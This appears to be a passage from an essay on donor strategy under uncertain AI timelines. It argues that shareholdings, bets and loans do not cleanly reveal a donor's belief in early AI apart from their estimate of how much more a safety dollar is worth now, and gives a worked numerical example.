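Only a bet can equalise the value of a dollar across scenarios. Owning AI shares is one such bet, but shareholdings are poor evidence of what donors think R is. Anthropic's founders and employees own its shares because they work there. Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default donate any equity from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. They do this to keep their policy grants independent of any financial interest. A funder that thinks R is high could reasonably make the same choice.

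A donor who expects AI soon can bet on it more directly with a loan, by borrowing a dollar now, spending it on safety, and repaying it with interest if AI turns out to be late. The first commenter had offered a bet on timelines, and thought people turned it down because they didn't really believe AI would come soon. People might also have turned it down because they doubted that extra money now would do much good.

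Even an accepted loan wouldn't separate a donor's probability of early AI from the donor's estimate of R. If a dollar does 1 unit of good in the late world whenever it is spent, a donor who puts the chance of early AI at 30% and R at 3 would repay up to $2.29 in the late world for each dollar borrowed now. A donor who puts the chance at 56% and R at 1 would accept the same terms.
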